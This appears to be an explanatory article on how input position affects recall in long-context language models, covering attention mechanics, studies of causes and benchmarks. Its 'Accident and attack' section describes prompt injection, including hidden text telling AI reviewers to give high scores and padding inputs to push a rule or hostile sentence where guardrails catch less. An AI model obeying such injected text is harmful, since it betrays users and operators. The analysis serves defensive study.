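# Positional weaknesses in long-context language models, and whether longer windows or hierarchical attention remove them

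## What is a position-based vulnerability?

A position-based vulnerability is a weakness in a language model that depends on where a piece of text sits in the model's input. For example, a model may answer a question correctly when the sentence it needs is on the first page of a long document, but incorrectly when that sentence is on page sixty. The word "vulnerability" comes from computer security, where it covers accidents as well as attacks. One definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms includes any known weakness that an actor or event "may intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". With a long input, a model can accidentally overlook a clause in a contract, and an outsider who writes part of the input can choose where to put a hostile sentence.

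### How a model reads its input

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts in one input. Early models of this kind often had windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens, a few pages at most. Windows of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, are now common, and some models accept a million or more.

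Nearly all of these models descend from the Transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Its central operation is attention, in which each token draws information from other tokens. The model represents every token as a vector (a list of numbers) and multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at that token, the key encodes what kind is available from it, and the value carries the information itself.

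Take one token with query q, and n tokens with keys k₁ … kₙ and values v₁ … vₙ. Attention first scores each of the n tokens by how well its key matches the query:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √dₖ

Here dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, which would slow training. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

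wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The output is the weighted sum w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ. Written for all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, the whole operation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

An attention head is one such unit. A model runs many heads in parallel in each layer and stacks the layers, so later layers work on vectors that already mix information from several positions.

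Because the weights add up to one, each added token reduces the share left for the others, an effect called dilution. Suppose the relevant token scores 2 and all the rest score 0. Its share of the weight falls from 71% with three other tokens to 0.7% with 999. To keep a 71% share in the longer input, its score would have to rise to about 7.8.

The attention formula contains no term for distance. A key 50,000 tokens back is scored the same way as an adjacent one. Vaswani and colleagues counted this as an advantage over recurrent networks, which had to pass information through every step in between. From the formula alone, one would expect performance to depend on the length of the context but not on where information appears in it.

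Two other parts of the design reintroduce position, and one is the causal mask. In a model that generates text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The mask enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The question therefore cannot affect how the model processes a document that comes before it. The mask also keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. The cache grows with every token and is one of the main reasons long inputs need so much memory.

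The other part is the position encoding. With neither a mask nor a position encoding, a Transformer cannot tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that shuffling the input tokens of such a network produces the same output vectors, shuffled in the same way. The proof does not carry over to masked attention. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) points out that the mask itself supplies some information about order, since the fifth token can draw on five tokens and the sixth on six. Most designs still add an explicit position signal. Vaswani and colleagues added sines and cosines of each token's position, at many wavelengths, to its vector, hoping the model would easily learn to attend by relative position. Many later models use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so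 that the attention score between two tokens reflects the distance between them.

### Measuring the effect of position

The depth of a piece of text, d, runs from 0 at the start of the input to 1 just before the question. A tester puts a fact at some depth, asks for it many times with different facts and fillers, and records how often the model gets it right. Repeating this at several depths gives the recall curve, p(d). Two numbers summarize the curve at a given input length:

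- positional gap = highest p(d) − lowest p(d)
- recency gap = mean recall in the last quarter of the input − mean recall in the first quarter

A positive recency gap means that the model uses late text better (recency), and a negative one means that it uses early text better (primacy). A gap near zero is harder to interpret. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that it can come from an even curve or from a preference that flips partway along the input. Similarly, a signed early-against-late score can miss a weak middle, so *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) compares the middle with the edges separately. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025), however, measures recency as the last position minus the middle one,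 so its figures are not directly comparable with a last-quarter-minus-first-quarter gap.

The positional gap measures differences in a model's answers, and it can be small even when the model's internal computation strongly favours certain positions. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, estimated how much each position contributes to the next-word prediction in windows of only ten words. Four models showed a strong bias towards recent words and a weaker one towards the first words, and this pattern barely changed between natural texts and a scrambled one (correlations above 0.99). The bias therefore doesn't require long inputs or difficult tasks, though whether it reduces accuracy depends on the task.

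Accuracy can also fall as inputs grow, regardless of where the needed fact appears. This is the length effect, and the invented figures below, in percent correct, show how it differs from the positional gap.

| Model | Input length (tokens) | Start | Middle | End | Average | Positional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| A | 128,000 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
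| B | 8,000 | 95 | 65 | 95 | 85 | 30 |
| B | 128,000 | 95 | 65 | 95 | 85 | 30 |
| C | 8,000 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| C | 128,000 | 75 | 50 | 85 | 70 | 35 |

Model A has only a length effect, model B has only a positional gap, and model C has both. A benchmark that averages over depths would give A and C exactly the same scores, even though moving a fact around doesn't affect A and can lower C's score by 35 points.

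Real systems show some counterpart to model A's pure length effect. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into evidence and question, put filler between the two, and checked whether the model could recite the evidence word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and question, and when the evidence stood right before the question. The last condition matters most here because it rules out bad placement as an explanation. However, the Gemini model in the study scored about six points higher on grade-school mathematics with 30,000 blank tokens between the evidence and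 question than with none.

### The 2023 finding

Interest in position grew rapidly after *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). *Lost in the Middle* tested four models (MPT-30B-Instruct, LongChat-13B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3), the last two also in versions with longer windows. The main task was question answering over several documents, using 2,655 real Google queries, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. One passage contained the answer, and the rest were the closest matches a search system could find that did not contain it. The researchers varied where the answer passage appeared.

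With 20 passages, or about 2,900 tokens, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the answer was in the first passage, 57.2% when it was in the fifth, 53.8% in the tenth, 55.4% in the fifteenth and 63.2% in the last. These figures form the U-shaped curve the paper is known for. The model scored 88.3% when given only the passage with the answer, and 56.1% from memory with no passages, so it did slightly worse with the answer in the tenth or fifteenth passage than with no passages at all.

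The positional gap here is 22 points. The recency gap, computed from the same five positions, is only about −3, because the low score at the fifth position lowers the average of the first quarter. The recency gap alone would suggest that the model performs fairly evenly across positions.

The gap was much smaller for Claude-1.3 (4.2 points) and MPT-30B-Instruct (4.5 points). With 2,655 questions, the sampling error is about one point per position, so these gaps are probably real, though subtracting the worst of five noisy figures from the best always exaggerates the gap a little. LongChat-13B had a gap of 16 points, but its accuracy hardly followed a U shape. It fell from 68.6% at the start to 52.5% at the fifteenth passage and recovered only to 55.0% at the end.

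The second task, key-value retrieval, used random identifiers instead of natural language. Each input listed 75, 140 or 300 pairs of identifiers, up to about 15,000 tokens, and the model had to return the partner of a given identifier, the key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect throughout. With 300 pairs, the longer-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped to 45.6% at its worst position, but it reached 100% when the researchers stated the key before the list as well as after it. This improvement is plausible given the causal mask, since a key that comes first can influence how the model processes every pair. The same change did little for question answering, which suggests that finding a matching string and using a relevant passage are somewhat different problems.

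Liu and colleagues also looked for causes of the U shape, which was present before instruction tuning (the later training that teaches a model to follow requests). Among the Llama-2 models, the smallest did best with information at the end of the input, while the two larger ones did best with information at either end. Flan-UL2, which reads its input without a causal mask, had a gap of only 1.9 points between its best and worst positions on inputs no longer than those it had trained on, but it was weak in the middle of longer inputs. A longer window did not help by itself. On 20 passages, the 16,000-token GPT-3.5-Turbo scored within 0.3 points of the 4,000-token version at every position. Liu and colleagues proposed that anyone who claims a model uses long inputs robustly should show that the difference between its best and worst positions, called the positional gap, is small.

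The models are old by current standards and the inputs short, and the U shape has not held up as a general rule. Veseli and colleagues found that it fades once the input fills more than half the window, leaving mainly an advantage for late text. Position still matters in newer systems. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on a mathematics problem in the middle of an 8,000-token input. When a second copy was added at the end, the models came within four points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end.

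### Accident and attack

Suppose a company's assistant has a standing rule against sending customer records outside the firm, and the rule is buried under 100,000 tokens of correspondence. If the model fails to apply the rule and forwards a record, that is an accident. The expected rate of such accidents is the average of 1 − p(d), where p(d) is the probability that the model correctly uses a fact or rule at depth d, and each depth is weighted by how often facts and rules appear there in ordinary documents.

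An attack differs from an accidental failure because someone chooses the depth at which the text appears. The usual form is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites news reports of researchers who hid white-on-white text in their manuscripts telling AI reviewers to give a high score. The paper's own injections worked at the beginning, middle and end of long documents. The target can also be a guardrail, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for unsafe content. According to *LongGuard* (2026), guardrails catch less unsafe text as the proportion of harmless text increases. NIST's glossary reasonably includes both deliberate exploitation and accidental triggering in its definition of *threat source*, but measurements of one are poor evidence about the other.

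Part of the reason is that an attacker can cause the worst case rather than the average one. Model B in the table misses 15% of facts if they fall equally often at the start, middle and end. An attacker who can pad the input until a particular rule lands in the middle can raise the miss rate for that rule to 35%.

Recall tests and injection tests also measure different behavior. In a recall test, the question gives the model a strong cue to find the hidden fact. An injected instruction has no such cue and must override the user's task. The probability o(d) that a model obeys a hostile sentence at depth d therefore need not follow the recall probability p(d). If a guardrail catches the sentence with probability g(d), and the model and guardrail fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability o(d) × (1 − g(d)). For example, if the model obeys 60% of the time at every depth, and the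 guardrail catches 90% of attacks at the start but 50% in the middle, the attack succeeds 6% of the time at the start and 30% in the middle. A recall test on the main model would not reveal this difference.

Better recall may even help the attacker. A model that reliably retrieves a contract clause from the middle of its input could just as reliably follow an injected instruction there, unless its training has also taught it which text to obey. A model can also have a positional gap of zero and still be unsafe, for example if an injection works nine times in ten at every depth.

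## Why do models read some positions better than others?

Researchers have proposed three main causes of uneven recall: the causal mask, the dilution of attention and the tasks a model trained on. All three operate at once in a working model, so much of the evidence comes from mathematical analysis and from small networks where researchers can vary one cause and hold the others fixed. Other experiments leave these causes in place and test whether answers improve when researchers move passages or change how much attention they receive.

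### The causal mask and depth

The causal mask puts late text at a disadvantage only when layers are stacked. In a single layer, the last token can attend to all the others directly. By the second layer, each token's representation already includes information from the tokens before it, so early text reaches the last position by many more routes than late text does.

Four tokens are enough to show the effect. Let attention be uniform: token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 splits its weight equally between tokens 1 and 2, and so on up to token 4, which gives each token a quarter. After two layers, position 4 holds the average of four mixtures. Token 1 makes up all of the mixture at position 1, half of the one at position 2, a third at position 3 and a quarter at position 4, so its share is

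¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 0.52

Token 4 appears only in the mixture at position 4, and its share is ¼ × ¼ ≈ 0.06.

| Influence on the last position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Three layers | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Two layers, half of each vector carried over unchanged | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

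In this example, none of the weights depend on what the tokens contain, yet after two layers token 1 has more than eight times the influence of token 4.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version. They multiplied the attention matrices of successive layers to get P⁽ᵗ⁾(i, j), the share of token i's content that comes from input token j at depth t. Under a causal mask the share from token 1 tends to one as the network gets deeper, and for every later token

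P⁽ᵗ⁾(i, j) ≤ C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The reason is that softmax weights are never exactly zero. Each layer mixes in a little more early text, while token 1 has nothing earlier to mix in. The proof assumes that the query and key matrices stay bounded, and so does the accumulated product of the value matrices. Together these keep every attention weight above some minimum. The proof also covers attention alone, with one head per layer and no residual connections. Restricting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the drift towards token 1 but doesn't stop it.

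The same researchers trained small attention-only networks to label an item by finding its match among eight labeled ones. Even when the matches were spread evenly across positions during training, deeper networks favored early items more strongly, whichever position encoding they used. Encodings that lower the scores of distant tokens weakened this bias.

Contrary to the theorem, real models do not collapse onto their first token, and they often use late text best. The theorem leaves out the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output so that part of each vector passes through unchanged. The last row of the table repeats the two-layer example with half of each vector carried over. Token 4 now has the most influence, followed by token 1, and the two middle tokens have the least, so influence forms a small U across the four positions.

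Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, solved this uniform case exactly for any number of tokens and layers. In long inputs without residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position x after H layers is

(ln(1/x))ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

The predicted influence of each input token on the final vector is flat across positions for one layer. With two or more layers, it grows without limit towards the start of the input. Residual connections add a spike at the last token, which makes the curve a U. Chowdhury measured how strongly the final vector of a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights responded to small changes in each of 2,048 input tokens. The measured curve closely matched the predicted U (rank correlation 0.99) and stayed almost the same without rotary position encodings. Pretraining left the overall U in place and added spikes where one document ended and another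 began.

So influence can be U-shaped across positions even before training. Chowdhury also claims that the effort to flatten position encodings is based on a misunderstanding of the problem, but this is less convincing. The argument that rotary encodings make no difference relies on queries and keys being random, which they are not after training.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, applied the same idea to trained models. They described each layer as

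R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A is the attention matrix, I leaves every token as it was, and λ is attention's share of the layer, between 0 and 1. They assumed that a later token's attention is, on balance, never shifted further back in the text than an earlier token's, which held almost exactly in the models they checked. Under this assumption, each extra layer of masked attention moves influence towards the start. A smaller λ moves it towards the end, and so does a position encoding that scores recent tokens higher. A U appears when these forces roughly balance, and the theory does not require every model to have one.

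Their theory also corrects the prediction of collapse. In an infinitely deep network, under boundedness assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, influence collapses onto the first token if and only if the λs of all layers add up to infinity. So a network that mixed half and half at every layer would still collapse. Real models have a few dozen layers, so the theorem gives the direction of the drift but not how far a particular model drifts.

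To test the theory on finite models, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured λ in ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters and predicted how much each input position should influence the next token. They scored the error as a distance between the predicted and measured profiles, where 0 means they are identical. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with a fixed half-and-half mix and 0.09 with the measured values of λ. They also rescaled the attention part of six models, and the influence of early and late positions moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. This intervention is better evidence than the fit because it changes the supposed cause. However, the main tests used inputs of only 256 tokens and measured influence rather than whether the models answered correctly.

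Rahimi and colleagues found that in ten-word windows, the importance of recent positions rose with every layer, while that of the first positions peaked early and then declined. This is probably compatible with the idea that depth strengthens primacy, though it seems to contradict it, because they measured the importance of the vector stored at each position partway through the network. By the last layer, only the vector at the final position matters, whatever it has absorbed from earlier text. Early tokens can therefore gain influence on the answer even as the vectors at their own positions become less important.

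### Dilution

The mask can explain an uneven curve, but it doesn't explain why a model that copes with 4,000 tokens fails at a million. Dilution is a better candidate. Suppose the relevant token scores 10 points above n − 1 others, which all score the same. Its attention weight is

w = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

If the relevant token scores 10 points higher than every other token, and the others all score the same, softmax gives it 0.84 of the attention weight at 4,096 tokens, 0.14 at 131,072 and 0.02 at 1,048,576. To keep half the weight among n tokens, it needs a lead of ln(n − 1), or about 8.3 points at 4,096 tokens, 11.8 at 131,072 and 13.9 at 1,048,576. The required lead grows slowly, but a trained model's fixed weight matrices limit how far apart two scores can be. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) proves that under such a limit, no token can hold nearly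 all the attention weight once the input is long enough.

The formula is too optimistic in assuming that irrelevant tokens all score the same. As *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out, a longer input is more likely to contain a distractor that scores well by coincidence. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, give a bound: if m other tokens score within Δ points of the relevant token, the relevant token's weight is at most 1 / (1 + m e^(−Δ)). For example, if 1% of 131,072 tokens come within two points, the relevant token gets at most 0.6% of the weight.

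In other respects the formula overstates the problem. It describes one head in one layer, but a model has many heads and layers that can find the same token. A small weight also may not change a layer's result, because transformers rescale their vectors between layers. *Exposing Attention Glitches* notes that this rescaling can restore a faint signal as long as few other tokens compete with it.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues came close to isolating dilution in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026). They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the document that answers a query. Each training input held 256 documents, and test inputs held up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. The documents could not attend to one another and position numbers restarted at each one, so a document's place in the list gave it no obvious advantage. On web search questions, the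 model named the right document 95.8% of the time at about 45,000 tokens and 0.2% at about a million.

In one late layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the output's overall size barely changed. Contributions from other documents had replaced it, which rescaling can't undo. But individual heads still ranked the right document highest more often than the model named it, so some of the information needed to identify it was still present.

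Gollapudi and colleagues recovered much of the loss with two changes to attention. They multiplied the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents and restricted some middle layers to a selection of the documents. Accuracy at a million tokens rose to 20.0%, about the same as the 20.2% of a conventional search model built on the same base.

Logarithmic scaling works because the softmax exponentiates the scores. If every score is multiplied by s·ln n, a lead of Δ becomes sΔ·ln n, and the relevant token's term in the softmax becomes n^(sΔ) times each of the others. When sΔ is greater than one, this term outgrows the n − 1 others combined, so the relevant token's share rises with length instead of falling. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), logarithmic scaling raised a full-attention model's accuracy at 64,000 tokens from 1% to 100% on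 finding a single hidden fact, and from 0% to 83% when the input held several similar ones. Accuracy on tracing a variable through a series of assignments rose only from 0% to 21%, but the unscaled model scored only 17% on that task at 16,000 tokens, so length was not the main difficulty.

Reasoning before the answer seems to help less when the input is long. Bansal and colleagues kept a software bug the same and increased the code around it from 5 lines to 10,000. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters dropped sharply, and written-out reasoning helped with short inputs but hardly at all with the longest. Each new token draws on the input through the same attention, so the evidence it can carry forward is limited by the attention weight it places on that evidence. Briefly retraining only the query matrices on the given input raised the 4-billion-parameter model's scores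 by an average of 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-document benchmarks. A stronger model might avoid this limit without retraining, since it needs to find the evidence only once and can then copy it into its reasoning, close to the answer.

Dilution alone produces a length effect and no positional gap, but it can turn a harmless positional bias into a gap. Suppose that, at any input length, a fact at the edge scores 10 points above every other token and the same fact in the middle scores 8 points above, a bias of two points. At 4,096 tokens the fact's weights in the two positions are 0.84 and 0.42, and at 131,072 tokens they are 0.14 and 0.02. If a head passes on a fact only when its weight is at least 0.1, it passes this one on from either position in the short input but only from the edge in the long input.

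### What training asks for

Training data can also create the U shape. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks on data in which the match was always the first or last item, the networks with position encodings became accurate at both ends and weaker in the middle. None of the other training distributions they tried produced that pattern, including one that spread the match evenly across positions.

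Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, varied the task rather than the position of the answer. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from random weights on lists of 64 nouns, using tasks from research on human memory. In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In running span, it had to repeat only the last one to seven items. In a combined version, it had to do both.

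Training on free recall produced nearly perfect accuracy at all positions. The primacy that the researchers report was mainly in the order of the output, which tended to begin with the first items on the list. Training on running span produced recency, as expected, since the task tests only recent items. When the two tasks were combined in training, the GPT-2 models' accuracy in repeating the full list became U-shaped. The larger Llama model still recalled almost everything, but now began its output from either end of the list. Results were similar on a task closer to ordinary pretraining, in which the models filled in missing stretches of a list of symbols, again with a much shallower U for Llama.

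Salvatore, Wang and Zhang interpret the U-shaped curve as an optimal adaptation to mixed demands. This is only partly persuasive. The combined task still required the models to recall every item, so each missed middle item was an error, and the same GPT-2 models had avoided such errors when free recall was their only task. It seems more likely that the models had too little capacity to meet both demands fully, and so recalled middle items less well. The shallower U in the larger model fits this explanation.

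The free-recall result also limits how much the causal mask can explain. These models had the mask and the residual connections that produce U-shaped influence, yet they recalled 64 items almost evenly when training required it. The mask still appeared to affect how they recalled them. A recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, showed strong primacy on the same task, while T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, was equally likely to start recalling from any point in the list. The two networks differ in more than reading direction, so this comparison is only suggestive.

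Many attention heads place much of their weight on the first token regardless of its content, and researchers call that token an attention sink. In the same paper, Wu and colleagues connect sinks to the mask, since the first token is the only one that every other token can reach, directly or indirectly. Sinks also make dilution worse. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that losing half the attention weight to a sink matters more when a million tokens share the rest than when 4,000 do.

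Salvatore, Wang and Zhang disabled attention in the layers with strong sinks. In free recall, accuracy fell most at the first item, but it also fell across the rest of the list. Running span showed no significant change. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U shape and much of their accuracy, while Llama got worse only near the start. Disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage, which suggests that the sink helps models recall the whole list. But the researchers disabled entire attention layers, which may have other functions. We therefore can't infer from this experiment what would happen in a model that never developed sinks, for instance because gates on its attention made them unnecessary.

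### Moving text and steering attention

If uneven attention causes uneven recall, giving a passage more attention should improve the answers that depend on it. *Attention Basin* (Yi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured attention from the question to each document in a list. In all ten models tested, documents at the two ends received more attention than those in the middle. The pattern disappeared when the researchers removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that the documents ran together. The attention mask and token order were unchanged, so neither can fully explain the pattern, which also depends on visible cues to where the list begins and ends.

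Yi and colleagues then used the pattern to arrange documents, with a method called AttnRank. It first averages a model's attention to each place in the list over a few hundred sample inputs, using the shallowest layer. For each new question, it puts the document that a search system ranks highest in the place that usually gets the most attention, the next-ranked document in the next-best place, and so on. With five documents per question, these were the average accuracies of the ten models, in percent, on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents:

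| Order of the documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57 | 32.75 |
| Best documents at both ends | 42.85 | 32.10 |
| Best document last | 43.55 | 34.50 |
| AttnRank | 44.72 | 34.72 |

AttnRank is about two points better than a random order, but only 1.2 and 0.2 points better than putting the best document last. Reordering changes both a document's position and the attention it receives, so the gain does not prove that attention was responsible. The test also used only five documents, which is a mild test of a problem that is supposed to grow with length.

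Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, used about 166 documents, or 28,000 tokens. Their starting point was attention sorting, a 2023 method that measures the attention each document receives as the model begins its answer, moves the most-attended documents to the end and repeats the process. Repetition is slow, so they estimated how much attention each position gets regardless of content, corrected the measurements for it and sorted only once. An automated research system carried out and wrote up the study, and its human authors reviewed it. Accuracy, in percent, was:

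| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.83 | 35.83 |
| One round | 94.83 | 47.17 |
| One round with correction | 94.83 | 55.83 |
| Five rounds | 95.50 | 70.67 |

The correction did not help the first model, which was already close to its best result after one round. For the second, which has a severe recency bias, it closed 37% of the gap between the results after one round and after five. That figure may be too high, because the researchers chose the settings on the same data they used for the results.

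Tang and colleagues conclude that repeated sorting does more than correct position bias. Another explanation is that a correction applied after reading comes too late. If a document in a weak position received almost no attention, its attention score is mostly noise, and adjusting the score can't recover what the model missed. Each new round of sorting lets the model read the document again from a better position. If so, position bias could still be the main problem, even though adjusting the scores once does not solve it.

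Steering changes attention while the model reads and leaves the text where it is. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, compared the keys of the same words when a question made them relevant and when it did not, and found directions in which relevance shifted the keys. Their method, SEKA, strengthens those directions in the tokens a user selects. In simplified form it replaces each selected key k with

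k′ = k + gPk

where P projects the key onto the relevant directions and g sets the strength. The change raises the attention scores of the selected tokens before the softmax divides up the weight.

Tests of SEKA on Qwen3 models used 30 passages, one of which held the answer. Strengthening attention to roughly the fifth through twenty-fifth passages turned the trough in the recall curve into a peak. Strengthening all 30 made the middle slightly worse relative to the ends, which makes sense because softmax weights depend on differences between scores. Limiting the change to between 41 and 48 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 288 key-value heads made the curve nearly flat, with little loss at either end. PASTA, an older method that edits attention weights after the softmax, mostly scored below the unmodified model.

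SEKA gives the strongest evidence here that attention affects positional recall, because the passages stay in place and only their keys change. It also shows that the models could use the middle passages once they attended to them. But someone has to choose the region and the number of heads, and the best setting varies with model size.

### What design and training can each change

A designer can change the mask, the strength of the residual path, the position encoding and how scores become weights. Scaling scores with length counters dilution directly and adds almost no computation. Removing the mask adds a lot of computation for a model that generates text, because the model could no longer reuse its KV cache. Attending to selected blocks reduces the number of competing tokens, but the model can't read a block that it did not select.

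A new attention mechanism does not change where answers lie in the training data or which parts of the input the training tasks require. Training seems able to outweigh the mask's effect at short lengths, since models recall 64-item lists almost evenly across positions. Nobody has shown that it can do so at 128,000 tokens, where dilution makes even a small bias harder to tolerate. A model with well-scaled attention scores and no attention sinks could still have a positional gap if its training rarely required anything from the middle of a long input.

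## Which benchmarks measure long-context recall, and which of them show position?

Most published long-context scores don't show whether a model recalls facts better from some positions than others. Several well-known benchmarks vary the depth of the needed fact, but few headline scores report each depth separately.

### How each test works

The single-needle test is the simplest. A tester inserts a sentence such as "The code for the archive door is 7316" at a chosen depth in a long, unrelated text and, after the text, asks for the code. The reply counts as correct if it contains 7316. The tester repeats this for every combination of depth and text length and records the accuracy for each, so the results can show directly how accuracy varies with position.

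The test is also very easy. Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, calls it "a simple lexical retrieval task". In the example, the words "code", "archive" and "door" appear in both the question and the fact, and nowhere else in the input. A flat curve therefore shows that the model can match words at any depth, which is weak evidence that it could apply a contract clause at any depth.

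RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues released in 2024, adds harder tasks. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia) sorts RULER's 13 tasks into four kinds. Retrieval tasks extend the needle test, for example with several facts or with decoys. Multi-hop tracing tasks scatter a chain of assignments through the text (X1 = 52310, later X2 = X1, later X3 = X2), and the model must find the variables that hold 52310. In aggregation tasks, the model must find, for example, the most frequent words in a long list. Question-answering tasks mix the passages needed for an answer with other passages from the same dataset. Software generates each input to a chosen length and checks whether the expected strings appear in the reply.

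RULER lengthens its question-answering tasks by adding distractor passages, so a lower score at 128,000 tokens could come from either the length or the larger number of plausible wrong passages. The blog post *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* points out that one source of the questions, SQuAD v2, dates from 2018 and that frontier models have effectively saturated it. A model that remembers an answer from training doesn't need the passage and does equally well wherever the passage is, which can hide a drop in recall at some positions.

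NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark from Adobe Research and LMU Munich, also tests recall of a single fact, but the question shares no key words with the fact. For example, the fact might be "Mara lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and the question "Which character has been to Paris?" The model has to connect the Eiffel Tower with Paris to tell that the sentence is relevant. NoLiMa places each fact at many evenly spaced depths and averages the results across depths for each context length.

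Ginsburg (2026), in *UNREAL*, uses a language model's own internal representations to pick out relevant chunks of the input, and the model then answers from those chunks alone. At 128,000 tokens, this raised accuracy on NoLiMa from 1.0% to 24.83%, so the distractors were clearly part of the problem. But about three-quarters of the answers were still wrong, either because the selected chunks didn't include the fact or because the model had the fact and failed to make the connection.

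MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell near-identical items apart. Google introduced the task, and OpenAI now reports results on the second version of its own edition. The input is a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, for example for a poem about tapirs, and gets a different poem each time. At the end, the model has to reproduce, say, the second tapir poem, with a given string of random characters in front. If the string is missing, the reply scores zero. Otherwise a program compares the reply with the right poem:

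similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. A model that returned exactly the first half of the right poem would score about 67%, so an MRCR score is an average similarity and not the share of questions answered correctly.

The repeated requests in MRCR appear at different depths, and a request's number roughly indicates its position, since the seventh of eight tends to come late. Splitting the scores by number would therefore give a crude curve of recall by position. The curve would be hard to interpret, though, because finding the seventh request may also require more counting than finding the first.

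HELM Long Context is a leaderboard that Mai and Attia assembled from five existing tasks. Two are RULER's question-answering tasks and one is MRCR. The other two come from ∞Bench, for which the model reads a whole novel and either answers multiple-choice questions or summarizes the plot. ∞Bench replaces the names of main characters so that models can't easily answer from memory. A program scores each summary by its overlap with a reference summary, so the score doesn't show which part of the novel a weak summary left out.

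Mai and Attia used 100 items per task and capped the input at 128,000 space-separated words, or roughly 170,000 tokens in English. They tested ten models with windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens, so the English inputs did not come close to filling any model's window. They took on the project partly because developers' own reporting was patchy. For Amazon's Nova Premier, which accepts a million tokens, they list no earlier long-context results from Amazon.

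LongBench v2 is closer to real work. It asks multiple-choice questions about documents, code repositories, structured data and long dialogues, with inputs from about 8,000 to 2 million words. Testers don't plant the evidence, so they can't choose its depth, and evidence spread across a whole repository has no single depth. Guessing also shrinks any gap in accuracy between depths. With four options, a model that finds the answer 90% of the time at one depth and 50% at another, and guesses otherwise, scores 92.5% and 62.5%, which reduces a 40-point gap to 30 points.

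Realistic material does not guarantee that a model has to use much of it. *Periscope* (Khan, 2026) divided each text into N chunks and arranged them in a grid with K rows and K columns, where K is the square root of N, rounded up. A model read each row (neighboring chunks) and each column (chunks sampled from across the whole text) separately and answered the same question every time. Each chunk received a score from its row and its column, and the model then read only the K best chunks. For a text of 2,500 chunks, the model would do 100 short readings and then read the 50 best chunks.

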